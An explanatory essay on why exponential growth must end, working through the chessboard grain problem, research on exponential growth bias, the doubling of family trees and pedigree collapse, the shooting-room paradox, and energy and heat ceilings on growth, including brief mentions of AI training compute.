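# Why exponential growth in population and computing cannot continue indefinitely

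## Doubling and the grains on the chessboard

Exponential growth is growth by the same percentage in each equal period, so the quantity doubles at regular intervals. Money at compound interest grows this way. So, for a while, do bacteria in a fresh culture, the early cases of an epidemic, human populations, and the computing power that companies use to train AI. Their growth cannot stay exponential because every physical quantity has a maximum set by physics or a finite supply, and steady doubling reaches that maximum sooner than most people expect. Arithmetic alone cannot determine when a particular trend will end, at what level, or for what reason.

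The usual illustration is a story about the invention of chess, though nobody knows whether anything like it happened. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) tells of a ruler named Shirhàm who liked the game so much that he let its inventor, Sissa ibn Dahir, name his own reward. Sissa asked for one grain of wheat for the first square of the board, two for the second, four for the third, and so on up to the sixty-fourth. The king thought the request foolishly small until he found that all the wheat there was would not be enough to meet it. Historians usually credit the earliest written version to the biographer Ibn Khallikan, in 1256. The calculation seems to be older, since al-Masudi mentioned in the tenth century that Indians worked out a progression on the squares of the board.

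### Adding up the board

Call the total number of grains $S$:

$$S = 1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{63}$$

Now double every term:

$$2S = 2 + 4 + 8 + \dots + 2^{64}$$

Subtracting the first line from the second cancels every term except $2^{64}$ and 1, so $S = 2^{64} - 1$, or 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 grains.

At 65 milligrams a grain, that much wheat weighs about 1.2 trillion tonnes, roughly 1,400 times the 2025/26 world harvest of 842 million tonnes. That harvest would run out on the 54th square. Many tellings use rice instead. At about 25 milligrams a grain, the rice would weigh some 460 billion tonnes, but farmers grow only a little over half a billion tonnes of milled rice a year, so the king would still owe more than 800 harvests.

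The same subtraction works for a board of any size. The first $n$ squares hold

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{n-1} = 2^n - 1$$

grains, and the next square holds $2^n$. So each new square holds one grain more than all the earlier squares put together. The fourth square has 8 grains, against 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 before it. The thirty-third has 4,294,967,296, against 4,294,967,295 on the whole first half of the board. A family tree traced backward, with two parents, four grandparents and eight great-grandparents, has the same property for as long as no ancestor appears in it twice.

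In a 1977 speech on energy, Jimmy Carter compared recent oil use with that of all earlier history. World oil consumption had been doubling in a little under ten years, so the world used more oil in the 1950s than in all the years before, and the same was true of the 1960s.

The property does not depend on the quantity doubling at each step. If it grows more slowly, the property still holds when the steps are grouped into periods of one doubling each. If it grows faster, the latest term is even larger relative to the sum of the earlier ones. For a sequence that starts at 1 and multiplies by $m$ each time, the first $n$ terms add up to $(m^n - 1)/(m - 1)$. With $m = 5$, each new term is four times the sum of all the earlier ones, plus one.

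The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil coined the phrase "the second half of the chessboard" in 1999 for the stage at which an exponential trend starts to have large economic effects. The first 32 squares need about 279 tonnes of wheat, which a rich king could supply, and the other 32 need more than four billion times as much. The number of grains doubles at the thirty-third square just as it did at the second. By then the pile is much larger compared with granaries and harvests, but the square at which its size becomes a problem depends on how much the granary holds.

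### Growth rates, doubling times and logarithmic scales

Most real quantities grow continuously instead of jumping from square to square. The formula is then

$$x(t) = x_0 e^{rt}$$

where $x_0$ is the starting value, $r$ the growth rate and $t$ the time. The quantity has doubled when $e^{rt} = 2$, so the doubling time is $\ln 2 / r$, or about $0.693/r$. The starting value has dropped out: a large quantity and a small one with the same growth rate take equally long to double.

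The rule of 70 estimates a quantity's doubling time in years by dividing 70 by its yearly percentage growth. At 2% a year, a quantity doubles in about 35 years. The rule works only for modest rates because it treats the yearly fractional increase $g$ as if it were the continuous growth rate $r = \ln(1 + g)$, which is close to $g$ when $g$ is small but well below it when $g$ is large. For anything that grows several-fold in a year, it is better to use the yearly multiple $m$, since the doubling time in months is exactly $12 \ln 2 / \ln m$.

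| Growth in a year | Yearly multiple | Rule of 70 | Exact doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 70 years | 69.7 years |
| 7% | 1.07 | 10 years | 10.2 years |
| 100% | 2 | 8.4 months | 12 months |
| 300% | 4 | 2.8 months | 6 months |
| 400% | 5 | 2.1 months | 5.2 months |

To go the other way, a doubling time of $T$ months means a yearly multiple of $2^{12/T}$.

The bottom rows are relevant to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

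Taking logarithms of the growth formula gives $\ln x = \ln x_0 + rt$, the equation of a straight line with slope $r$. This is why people plot such data on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. On an ordinary scale, a graph of the chessboard is nearly useless. If the bar for the last square is a metre tall, the bar for the 54th is about a millimetre, and the earlier ones disappear into the axis. On a logarithmic scale, all 64 squares lie on one line. Changes in the growth rate are also easy to see, since the line bends down when the percentage rate falls and up when it rises. But a logarithmic scale obscures absolute size, because the last centimetre of the line looks like every other centimetre even though more has been added there than in all the rest.

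Exponential growth can be slow. The term means growth by a constant percentage, and that percentage can be tiny. At 0.1% a year, a quantity takes nearly 700 years to double. Suppose one account holds 100 dollars and earns 1% compound interest each year, while another holds 100 dollars and its owner adds 10 dollars every year. The first account eventually catches up, but only after more than 360 years. Teichman and Zamir similarly note that exponential growth tends to look slower than other kinds in its early stages.

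### How people misjudge it

Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how badly people extrapolate such growth, an error they call exponential growth bias. In Wagenaar and Sagaria's founding experiment, published in 1975, participants saw an index of air pollution for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and intuitively forecast its value five years later. Teichman and Zamir's summary of the study gives the right answer as 25,000. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, a 1977 follow-up by Timmers and Wagenaar, gives the more exact figure of 22,026, which is $e^{10}$. In some versions of the task, 90% of the participants gave less than half the correct figure, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it. Drawing the series as a curve did not help, and neither did asking for the forecast one year at a time.

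Timmers and Wagenaar describe the typical answer with a simple model, in which people apply the right kind of rule with far too small an exponent. For series of numbers, most people took in about a fifth of the true exponent, and for graphs about a twenty-fifth. In the pollution example the index really multiplies by 2.72 each year. Somebody who registers a fifth of the exponent multiplies by 1.22 instead, and after five years arrives at about 400. (The model also has a second parameter, a general willingness to name large numbers, and this varied a lot from person to person.)

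Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed", and Teichman and Zamir report two of the complaints against it: the series was not truly exponential, and air pollution need not grow exponentially. The first complaint seems unlikely to explain the result. The numbers are powers of $e$ rounded to whole numbers, so the yearly ratios vary between about 2.3 and 2.9, but even the lowest ratio, applied five times, takes 148 past 10,000. The second complaint is harder to dismiss. A participant who wrote down 1,000 may have followed the arithmetic but doubted that pollution would keep rising at that rate, whatever the question told them to assume, and 1,000 could well have been the better forecast.

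Later experiments used other designs. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students the same period of growth as three, five or seven numbers. More data made the forecasts worse. Students who saw seven points gave answers about a third as large as those who saw three, probably because the steps between neighbouring numbers looked smaller. Students did much better with falling series. When Timmers and Wagenaar showed 35 students series such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, the best quarter of them extrapolated correctly. Most of the change in a falling series has already happened when the forecast begins, which leaves far less to predict than in a rising series.

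*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) describes an online experiment run on 25 and 26 March 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, with 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering. Some students had to estimate how many cases a country would have in 30 days if it started with 974 and the number grew by 26% a day. The correct answer is about a million. Their median guess was 15,000, and 90% of them guessed too low. Adding 26% of the original 974 each day, without compounding, gives about 8,600, so the typical guess was only a little above linear growth.

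Other students were told that cases doubled every three days, which is the same growth. Their median guess was 256,000, still too low but seventeen times higher than the other group's. The gain makes sense because thirty days is then ten doublings, or a factor of 1,024, which is easier to work out mentally than $1.26^{30}$. Asking for a time instead of a number of cases helped even more. When students were asked how long the country would take to reach a million cases, the median answer was the correct 30 days with either description of the growth.

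Americans made a similar error about the coronavirus epidemic as it spread. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked online participants to estimate the number of US cases on each of the five days up to 21 March 2020. The estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7%. In another of their studies, they told all participants the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then asked them to forecast the number 15 days ahead. Participants who first wrote down forecasts for four intermediate dates, three days apart, gave final forecasts 173% higher than those who forecast only the final number.

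That is hard to reconcile with the 1975 result, where going step by step made no difference. Lammers and colleagues suggest that people learn more readily about a threat that affects them personally. The difference may also arise because the steps in their study matched the doubling time, so participants only had to double the number they had just written down, while participants in 1975 first had to work out the multiplier from the data.

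All of these tasks test whether people underestimate growth while it continues. People can also forget that the doublings have to stop, but there is much less evidence about this mistake because experimenters usually tell participants to assume that nothing interferes with the growth. The closest test is a 1979 experiment by Wagenaar and Timmers, which Teichman and Zamir describe. Participants watched small squares representing duckweed spread exponentially over a pond on a computer screen, and predicted when the pond would be full. They underestimated the growth, so they predicted that the pond would fill later than it did. Many people make the same mistake on a well-known puzzle, in which a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. Asked when the patch covers half the lake, they answer day 24, but the right answer is day 47.

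Someone who uses the formula instead of intuition can avoid underestimating exponential growth but still extrapolate it too far. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most or all of the processes people call exponential have a limited carrying capacity, and that a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, may describe them better over the long run. The epidemic they used as an example the year before shows the problem. At 26% growth a day, the formula gives a million cases on day 30, which was the correct answer to their question. By day 69 it gives 8.2 billion, more people than were alive in 2020.

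## Doubling each generation and the number of people who have ever lived

A family tree traced backward doubles at each step, so it has $2^n$ places for ancestors $n$ generations back. At $n = 37$ that makes 137 billion places, more than the number of people who have ever lived. The total number of places from the parents back to generation $n$ is $2^{n+1} - 2$, which reaches about 137 billion one generation earlier, at $n = 36$. If a generation lasts 28 years, 36 generations span about a thousand years.

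The usual estimate of how many people have ever been born comes from *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* by the Population Reference Bureau (PRB), a demographic research organisation in Washington. The latest revision, from November 2022, gives a total of 117,020,448,575. PRB expects roughly 135 million births a year from then until 2035, so the total at the end of 2026 should be about 117.6 billion. PRB starts with two people in 190,000 BCE, takes rough population figures for a dozen later dates and assumes steady growth between them. It then applies a birth rate to each period: 80 births a year per 1,000 people until 1 CE, 60 until 1750, and fewer since.

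Most of those twelve digits are meaningless, because demographic data cover less than 1% of human existence and 47% of the births in the estimate fall before 1 CE. One row of the table also looks inconsistent with PRB's own assumptions. It has the population growing from 2 million to 5 million between 50,000 and 8000 BCE, with 80 births per 1,000 people a year, but only 1.1 billion births. Even a constant population of 2 million would have had 6.7 billion births over those 42,000 years, and steady growth to 5 million gives 11 billion. The 1.1 billion may be left over from an earlier version of the calculation, since starting from two people in 50,000 BCE gives about that number. Correcting that row alone would raise the total to about 127 billion. PRB also suspects that its method gives too low a figure, but because the population probably fluctuated in prehistory and may have been larger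 on average than steady growth implies.

Errors of this size hardly affect a doubling argument. If the true number of people ever born were twice PRB's figure, the running total would pass it one generation further back, and if it were ten times as large, four generations further back. The assumed length of a generation has a bigger effect on the count at a given date. Murphy (2004), in *Tracing Very Long-Term Kinship Networks Using SOCSIM*, uses 30 years and gets just over 10 billion places a thousand years ago. *Zen and deep evolution* uses 25 years and gets 1.1 trillion, at a time when Europe had about 50 million people.

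Only people alive at about the right time can fill the places in any one generation, so the limit for each generation is much lower than the number of people ever born. PRB estimates that the world population in 1200 was 450 million. Twenty-nine generations back, at roughly that date, the tree has 537 million places.

### Which assumption is false

An argument of this kind, called a reductio, refutes a set of assumptions by deriving something impossible from them. The assumptions here are that everyone has two biological parents, that a different person fills each place in the family tree, and that about 117 billion people have ever lived. Together they imply that one person has more ancestors than the total number of people who have ever lived, so at least one assumption is false. Logic alone does not determine which, so identifying it requires other knowledge.

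Biology fixes the number of parents at two. The population estimate is uncertain, but no plausible revision would provide enough people to fill the family tree without repeats. Derrida, Manrubia and Zanette (1999), in *Statistical properties of genealogical trees*, follow the tree back 4,000 generations, to the first anatomically modern humans, where it has about $10^{1200}$ places. The whole population at that time was probably a few thousand people. The assumption that a different person fills each place must therefore be false, and the same people must appear many times.

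The number of places in the family tree, however, does keep doubling with each generation back, for as long as people have had two parents. Each place is a route, such as "mother's father's mother", that leads to a real person. The number of routes has no upper limit because any number of them can lead to the same person.

The world has about 8.2 billion people. If that number doubled every generation, it would reach 16, 33, 66 and then 131 billion, so after four doublings more people would be alive at once than the 117 billion born so far. That is not a contradiction, because future births would also add to the total ever born. To show that the doubling cannot continue, we need a limit on how many people can be alive at once. Standing room is a very generous limit. After fifteen doublings, or about 420 years, there would be nearly two people on every square metre of land, including Antarctica.

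Here the figure counts each living person once, and each needs space and food, so reinterpreting the numbers can't allow the doubling to continue. If the limit is real, the growth rate has to change. The Population Reference Bureau (PRB) projects 9.75 billion people in 2050, only 22% more than in 2022.

The human population also cannot have doubled every generation in the past. If it had, reaching 8.2 billion today would imply less than one person 33 generations ago, around the year 1100, when hundreds of millions were actually alive. By PRB's figures, the population grew by about 0.05% a year from 8000 BCE to 1 CE, doubling about every 1,350 years.

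Repeated doubling gives an impossible number of people in both cases. The population has to stop doubling, but the number of places in a family tree can keep doubling because the same ancestor can fill more than one. Before concluding that any other quantity must stop doubling, it helps to check whether the count can include the same thing more than once.

The doubling of a person's descendants each generation is easy to mistake for population growth. In a population of constant size, each couple has on average two children who grow up to have children of their own. Each person therefore has two children, four grandchildren, eight great-grandchildren and $2^n$ lines of descent after $n$ generations, although the population has not grown. The numbers double because every child has two parents and is counted once for each of them.

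### Pedigree collapse

Genealogists call the repetition of ancestors in a family tree pedigree collapse. A marriage between first cousins is the simplest common example. First cousins share one pair of grandparents, so their child has at most six different great-grandparents instead of eight. The shared couple's ancestors also appear twice, so one generation further back there are at most 12 different people instead of 16, then 24 instead of 32, and so on. A single cousin marriage therefore reduces the maximum number of distinct ancestors by a quarter in each of these generations, but that number still doubles with each generation back.

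To keep the number of distinct ancestors below a fixed ceiling, the collapses have to keep happening. How much they slow the growth depends on how closely the couples are related. Suppose every marriage in the tree is between first cousins, and let $A_n$ be the number of distinct ancestors $n$ generations back. The mother and the father each have $A_{n-1}$ ancestors in that generation. They share at least the ancestors of one pair of siblings, which number $A_{n-2}$, and if they share no others then

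$$A_n = 2A_{n-1} - A_{n-2}$$

Starting from 2 and 4, this gives 6, 8, 10 and so on, so the growth is no longer exponential. For second cousins, the shared couple is one generation further back, so the last term becomes $A_{n-3}$ from the fourth generation on. The sequence is then 2, 4, 8, 14, 24, 40 and so on, and its growth factor approaches the golden ratio, about 1.618.

| Generations back | No shared ancestors | Every couple second cousins | Every couple first cousins |
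|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 286 | 20 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 4,356,616 | 60 |

The English genealogist Brian Pears also gives a figure of 4,356,616 for this case, according to Family Tree Magazine's *What Is Pedigree Collapse?*. That is more than the whole population of England, which the magazine puts at 2.5 million in 1215. So even if everyone in the country had married a second cousin, there would not have been enough people to fill the tree without further repeats. Most of the overlap must come from couples who are much more distantly related and usually don't know it.

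Well-documented family trees show some of this repetition. Derrida and his co-authors examined the tree of Edward III of England, which contains almost a thousand people, and found that some appear in as many as six places. Medieval nobles married within a small class, so ancestors began to repeat sooner in their trees than in most.

### How quickly family trees merge

Mathematicians use a simple model to see what happens when nobody deliberately marries a relative. The population has $N$ people in every generation, and each child gets two parents at random from the previous generation. The number of children per person follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 2, so the probability of having $k$ children is $2^k e^{-2}/k!$.

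Pick somebody alive today and let $S$ be the share of a past generation who are not that person's ancestors. A member of the generation before is a non-ancestor only if all of his or her children are non-ancestors, which has probability $S^k$ for somebody with $k$ children. Averaging over the possible numbers of children gives the share for that earlier generation:

$$S_{\text{next}} = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{2^k e^{-2}}{k!} S^k = e^{2S-2}$$

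Further back, $S$ settles at about 0.203, a solution of $S = e^{2S-2}$. So roughly 80% of a sufficiently remote generation are ancestors of the person chosen. The other 20% include the 13.5% who had no children, and people whose lines died out later.

The share who are ancestors, $x = 1 - S$, follows the rule $x_{\text{next}} = 1 - e^{-2x}$. When $x$ is small, this is almost exactly $2x$, so the number of distinct ancestors doubles just as the number of places does. As $x$ grows, more and more of the places go to people who are already in the tree. In a population of a million the rule gives these numbers:

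| Generations back | Places in the tree | Distinct ancestors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 31,700 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 492,000 |
| 25 | 33.6 million | 790,000 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 797,000 |

The second column keeps growing exponentially, while the third follows an S-shaped curve and levels off. They are nearly the same for the first ten generations. Graham Coop's *Our vast, shared family tree* describes a simulation of the process with 100,000 people. In it, 508 distinct ancestors filled the 512 places nine generations back, and fewer than 25,000 filled the 32,768 places fifteen generations back. The formula predicts 509 and 24,500.

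In a population of constant size, about 80% of the people in a remote generation are ancestors of everyone alive today, and the other 20% have no living descendants. *On the genealogy of a population of biparental individuals* (Derrida, Manrubia and Zanette, 2000) shows that two randomly chosen people have almost entirely different ancestors in recent generations and almost entirely the same ones in remote generations. The paper measures this similarity by comparing how often each ancestor appears in the two family trees. Going back in time, the similarity rises from 1% to 99% within about 14 generations, whatever the size of the population. For a constant population of a million, the midpoint of that rise is about 20 generations ago. In a population growing at a rate taken from English families between 1350 and 1986, about 14% of a remote generation have no living descendants, instead of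 20%.

Chang (1999), in *Recent common ancestors of all present-day individuals*, asked how many generations back the most recent common ancestor of everyone alive lived. In the random-mating model the answer is about $\log_2 N$ for a population of $N$, or 20 generations for a million people. Following one person's descendants forward shows why. A child is a descendant if either parent is, so if a share $y$ of one generation are not descendants, the share in the next is $y^2$. While the descendants are few, their number roughly doubles each generation, so they reach half the population in about $\log_2 N$ generations. The share who are not descendants then falls from 50% to 25%, 6%, 0.4% and 0.0015%, and one generation later everyone in a population of a million is probably a descendant.

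Some families take longer to grow because they survive for several generations through a single child. Allowing for all of them lengthens the time to about $1.77 \log_2 N$ generations, which is how far back one must go before every person with any living descendants is an ancestor of everyone alive today.

For six billion people, Chang's formula places a common ancestor only 32.5 generations ago, or about 975 years. This cannot be right, since people in Peru and Norway were not choosing partners from the same population in the eleventh century. Murphy notes that Chang called such an application "an obvious misuse".

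Rohde, Olson and Chang (2004), in *Modelling the recent common ancestry of all living humans*, therefore built models with continents, smaller regions and only a little migration between them. In these models, the common ancestor still lived just a few thousand years ago. *Realistic calculation of the date of our most recent common ancestor* (2006) reports the dates. In one version, the common ancestor lived in about 55 CE, and all living people have the same ancestors before about 2000 BCE. Very conservative settings move these dates back to 1415 BCE and 5353 BCE.

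Isolation could make these dates wrong, because a single completely separate group would push them back to before the separation. The anthropologist John Hawks discusses the hardest case, Tasmania, in *When did humankind's last common ancestor live?*. Rising seas cut the island off some 12,000 years ago, and there is no evidence that anyone crossed the strait again until European ships arrived in the 1600s. By about a century after British settlement in 1803, all surviving descendants of Aboriginal Tasmanians also had ancestors from elsewhere, so everyone alive today can still have a recent common ancestor. However, if the isolation was complete, the date for identical ancestors is too recent. Somebody who lived in Tasmania 5,000 years ago may well have descendants today, but two centuries is far too short for those descendants to include everyone in China.

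Science News' *Europe is one big family* reports that Peter Ralph and Graham Coop found genetic evidence that virtually all living Europeans share a set of ancestors from about 1,000 years ago.

The 80% figure also refers only to adults. Murphy simulated a population that began with 4,000 people, using birth, death and marriage rates based on English records. About three-quarters of the people born had no descendants 500 years later, mostly because they died before they could have children. By then, those who did have descendants were ancestors of nearly everyone.

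### The last generation and the shooting room

If a population doubles each generation and then stops, the last generation, like the last square of the chessboard, holds just over half of everyone who has ever lived in it. By contrast, PRB estimates that the people alive in 2022 were 6.8% of all humans ever born. Still, any member of a doubling population seems to have reason to expect that the end is near, because if more than half of all members are in the last generation, the odds of being one of them look better than even.

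The philosopher John Leslie devised a puzzle that tests this reasoning, called the shooting room, in connection with his Doomsday Argument, which uses a person's place among all humans ever born to estimate how soon humanity will end. *The Shooting-Room Paradox and Conditionalizing on Measurably Challenged Sets* (Bartha and Hitchcock, 1999) describes a version in which an executioner calls one person into a room and rolls two dice. On a double six, he kills everyone in the room and the game ends. On any other roll, he lets them go and calls in a new group, first of nine people, then ninety, then nine hundred, and so on. If the game ends in any round after the first, exactly 90% of everyone who entered the room dies.

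Suppose he calls a man named George. George will die only on a double six, so his chance of dying is 1/36. His mother, Tracy, then hears that the game has ended, but not whether George survived. She knows that he took part and that 90% of the participants are dead, so she puts the chance of his death at 0.9. Yet both of them already knew that the game would end with probability 1. It is hard to see how the news could raise the probability of his death from 1/36 to 0.9.

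The game is certain to end only if the supply of people is infinite, and in that case Tracy's reasoning fails under ordinary probability theory. She assumes that George was equally likely to have any place in the queue. But infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1, because their sum is zero if each is zero and infinite if each is larger. George's chance of having a particular place must therefore shrink toward zero far down the queue, and Bartha and Hitchcock prove that the answer is then 1/36 for Tracy too, however the probabilities are distributed. *The Dice Room, Human Extinction, and Consistency of Bayesian Probability Theory* makes the same objection to a version with groups of 10, 100 and so on. The nine-tenths argument requires each group to be ten times as likely to contain a given person as the one before, which cannot continue forever.

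With a finite supply of people, everybody can have an equal chance of each place in the queue, but the game may run out of people before a double six ends it. If the groups double in size (1, 2, 4 and so on), the present world population is enough for 32 rounds. The chance of getting through all of them without a double six, so that nobody dies, is $(35/36)^{32}$, or 41%. The statement that more than half the players die is therefore true only of games that end in a double six.

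Now imagine playing this finite game many times. Each group that enters the room faces the same 1/36 risk, so over all the games 1/36 of the players die, regardless of how the groups grow. The games that run out of people are fewer than half of the total, but each of them calls 4.3 billion players, and together they account for about 17/18 of everyone called. The remaining 1/18 of players are in games that end in a double six, and about half of those players die:

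$$\frac{1}{18} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{36}$$

Bartha and Hitchcock do the same calculation for their own groups. Given that the executioner has called George, the probability that his game ends without a double six approaches 157/162 as the maximum number of rounds increases. The probability of a double six therefore approaches 5/162, and 5/162 times 0.9 is again 1/36.

George and Tracy are therefore both right in the finite game. Before the roll, George should say 1/36. When Tracy learns that a double six ended the game, she learns something that was unlikely for a game with George in it, and she should change her answer to 0.9. (Bartha and Hitchcock argue that both answers can also stand with an infinite population, but they have to give up a standard rule of probability, countable additivity, to get there.)

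In a population that doubles each generation, the last generation will contain more than half of all members who have ever lived. But every earlier generation also contained more than half of the members who had lived up to that time, so belonging to the largest generation so far is no evidence that it will be the last.

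## Turning a physical limit into a date

To work out when growth must stop, one needs the quantity's present value, its growth rate and a ceiling, meaning the largest value it can reach. Call the ceiling $K$ and the present value $x_0$. Growth at rate $r$ reaches the ceiling when $x_0 e^{rt} = K$, and taking logarithms gives the time left:

$$t = \frac{\ln(K/x_0)}{r}$$

The formula uses only the logarithm of the headroom, $K/x_0$, so very different ceilings give similar dates. A ceiling 1,000 times higher allows about ten more doublings, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and at 3% growth those take another 230 years. The growth rate matters much more, since halving it doubles the time. A quantity that has room to grow a millionfold and grows at 2% a year reaches its ceiling in about 690 years. Raising the ceiling tenfold would add 115 years, while lowering the growth rate to 1% would add 690.

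In *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, the physicist Bartlett (1978) illustrates exponential growth toward a limit with bacteria in a bottle. One bacterium goes in at 11:00, the number doubles every minute, and the bottle is full at noon. At 11:55 it is only 3% full. If the bacteria find three more empty bottles at 11:59, when the first is half full, all four are full at 12:02. Bartlett also recalls someone writing to a newspaper in Boulder, Colorado, that population growth was not a problem because the valley had 15 times as much open space as developed land. Filling that space would take four doublings, which puts the valley at 11:56 on the bacteria's clock.

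Placing a growing quantity on that clock requires knowing the size of the bottle, which is the limit on its growth. Toback's *The AI Bottle* suggests that AI may be at 11:55, a few doublings from saturation, but doesn't give a limit. Without one, the same growth is equally consistent with 11:10, when many more doublings would remain.

### Flows and stocks

Sunlight is a flow: however much people used last year, the same amount arrives this year. The formula above applies directly, and once demand reaches the ceiling it can stay there. Oil is a stock, so what matters is the total that people have used. If consumption is $D_0$ a year now and grows at rate $r$, the total used by time $t$ is

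$$Q = \int_0^t D_0 e^{rs}\,ds = \frac{D_0}{r}\left(e^{rt} - 1\right)$$

Setting $Q$ equal to the stock $R$ gives what Bartlett calls the exponential expiration time:

$$t = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{rR}{D_0} + 1\right)$$

Here $R/D_0$ is the number of years the stock would last if consumption stayed constant. A stock that would last 1,000 years at constant consumption lasts about 240 years if consumption grows by 1% a year, 150 at 2% and 115 at 3%. Cutting growth from 2% to 1% less than doubles the time, so slower growth helps a little less than it does with a flow.

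Bartlett points out that the formula assumes consumption grows steadily until the last unit is gone and then drops to zero. In practice, a scarce resource gets expensive and people cut back before it runs out. The formula therefore gives the latest date steady growth could continue until, and some of the resource may still be in the ground at that point.

### Ceilings on energy use

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, April 2026) applies these formulas to all the energy people use, about 633 exajoules (1 EJ = $10^{18}$ joules) a year. For each ceiling, the paper calculates a coefficient $k$, which is the logarithm in the relevant formula. The time left is $k/r$, and the number of doublings left is $k/0.693$.

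| Ceiling | $k$ | Years at 1% | Years at 3% | Years at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 9.1 | 910 | 300 | 60 |
| Waste heat boils the planet | 10.0 | 1,000 | 330 | 67 |
| Deuterium in the oceans | 19.3 to 22.0 | 1,930 | 680 | 147 |
| The Sun's whole output | 30.6 | 3,060 | 1,020 | 204 |
| Expansion at the speed of light | 35.5 to 43.6 | 4,360 | 1,340 | 237 |

Two of the coefficients are ranges because the growth rate $r$ also appears inside their logarithms. As $r$ rises, $k$ rises for deuterium and falls for expansion at the speed of light.

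Sunlight could supply at most 5.5 million EJ a year, about 8,600 times present energy use. Energy use would reach that limit after only 13 doublings, even if perfect collectors caught all the sunlight heading for Earth and left none for plants.

Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater, could fuel fusion reactors. The oceans hold enough to last 25 billion years at present energy consumption. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium would last about 1,000 years at that rate, or 115 years if consumption grew 3% a year. The deuterium supply is over 20 million times larger, but with the same growth it would last only 680 years.

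People on Earth could not burn all the deuterium at 3% growth anyway, because nearly all the energy they use becomes heat, which the planet has to radiate into space. The rate at which it radiates heat rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so more heat means a hotter surface. In the last year before the deuterium ran out, the waste heat would be about 34,000 times the amount needed to boil the planet.

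Nachtrieb and Smith's calculation of the boiling date has a small flaw. Their $k$ of 10.0 implies a starting temperature of about 255 kelvin (−18 °C), the Earth's temperature without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the real average of 288 kelvin, with a greenhouse effect of constant strength, gives a $k$ of about 9.3. The lower value brings the date forward by 70 years at 1% growth and by 5 years at 15%. *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, in Scientific American, puts boiling a little over 400 years away, which fits growth of about 2.3% a year.

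Boiling is also a very high limit, and *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) uses two lower ones. Warming of about 6 °C might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide, and warming of about 42 °C could cause the planet to start losing its water to space. In the paper's energy-balance equation, these correspond to roughly 520 and 4,400 times today's waste heat, so $k$ is 6.3 and 8.4. Choosing the 6 °C limit instead of Nachtrieb and Smith's boiling point lowers the ceiling by a factor of about 42, but brings the date forward by only 375 years at 1% growth and 25 years at 15%.

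Solar power adds less heat than fusion or fossil fuels because most of the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. Balbi and Lingam calculate that the extra heat, which comes from light the planet would otherwise have reflected, is at most about 30% of the energy collected. Solar power therefore avoids much of the heat problem, but it can't grow past the sunlight ceiling, which is slightly lower than the boiling limit.

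The date depends heavily on the growth rate. The Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko, whom Balbi and Lingam quote, wrote in 1969 that at the growth rate of the time, the heat humans produce would rival the heat Earth receives from the Sun in less than two hundred years. Reaching that point so soon requires growth of about 5% a year. Energy use grew by an average of 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024, and at that rate the same point is about 400 years away.

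The British physicist John Fremlin did a similar calculation for population in *New Scientist* in 1964. According to *Time*, he started with 3 billion people, doubling every 37 years, and assumed technology would remove one obstacle after another. Exterminating land wildlife, giving up meat and farming plankton would feed 3,000 billion people by 2334. Satellite mirrors that warmed the poles would feed five times as many, and synthetic food would support a million billion, or two people per square metre. The final limit was heat from bodies and machinery. At 60 million billion people, living 120 to the square metre in 2,000-storey buildings, the Earth's outer surface would glow orange-red.

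A 20-million-fold increase in population takes only 24 doublings, or about 900 years. The mirrors, a vast engineering project, account for 86 of those years. Fremlin was half joking, but he argued that people have to choose a density at which to stop growing, or they will reach the heat limit.

The limit on energy use is far higher beyond the Earth. The Sun's total output is about 19 trillion times present energy use, and a swarm of solar collectors around it, known as a Dyson sphere, could in principle capture it all. In 1964, the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev calculated that energy use growing by 1% a year would reach this level in 3,200 years. Sixty years later, Nachtrieb and Smith calculated 3,060 years for the same growth rate. The remaining time fell by 140 years because energy use grew about twice as fast as Kardashev assumed.

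### Expansion at the speed of light

After the Sun come other stars. Suppose a civilisation uses all the starlight inside a sphere of radius $R$, and the stars are evenly spread. Its energy supply is proportional to the volume, and so to $R^3$. The percentage growth rate of $R^3$ is three times that of $R$, and $R$ cannot grow faster than the speed of light, $c$:

$$r = \frac{3}{R}\frac{dR}{dt} \le \frac{3c}{R}$$

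Growth at a constant rate $r$ is therefore possible only while the radius $R \le 3c/r$. Light travels one light-year per year, so the largest radius is 300 light-years at 1% growth, 100 at 3% and 20 at 15%. Under Nachtrieb and Smith's assumptions, the stars within 20 light-years produce roughly 140 times the Sun's output, so expanding to those stars adds only 33 years of growth at 15%.

Even if expansion proceeds at the speed of light, the volume reached grows only as the cube of time, so its growth rate is $3/t$. After 1,000 years the rate is 0.3% a year, and after 10,000 years it is 0.03%. It eventually falls below any fixed percentage, no matter how bright the stars are or how efficiently anyone uses them.

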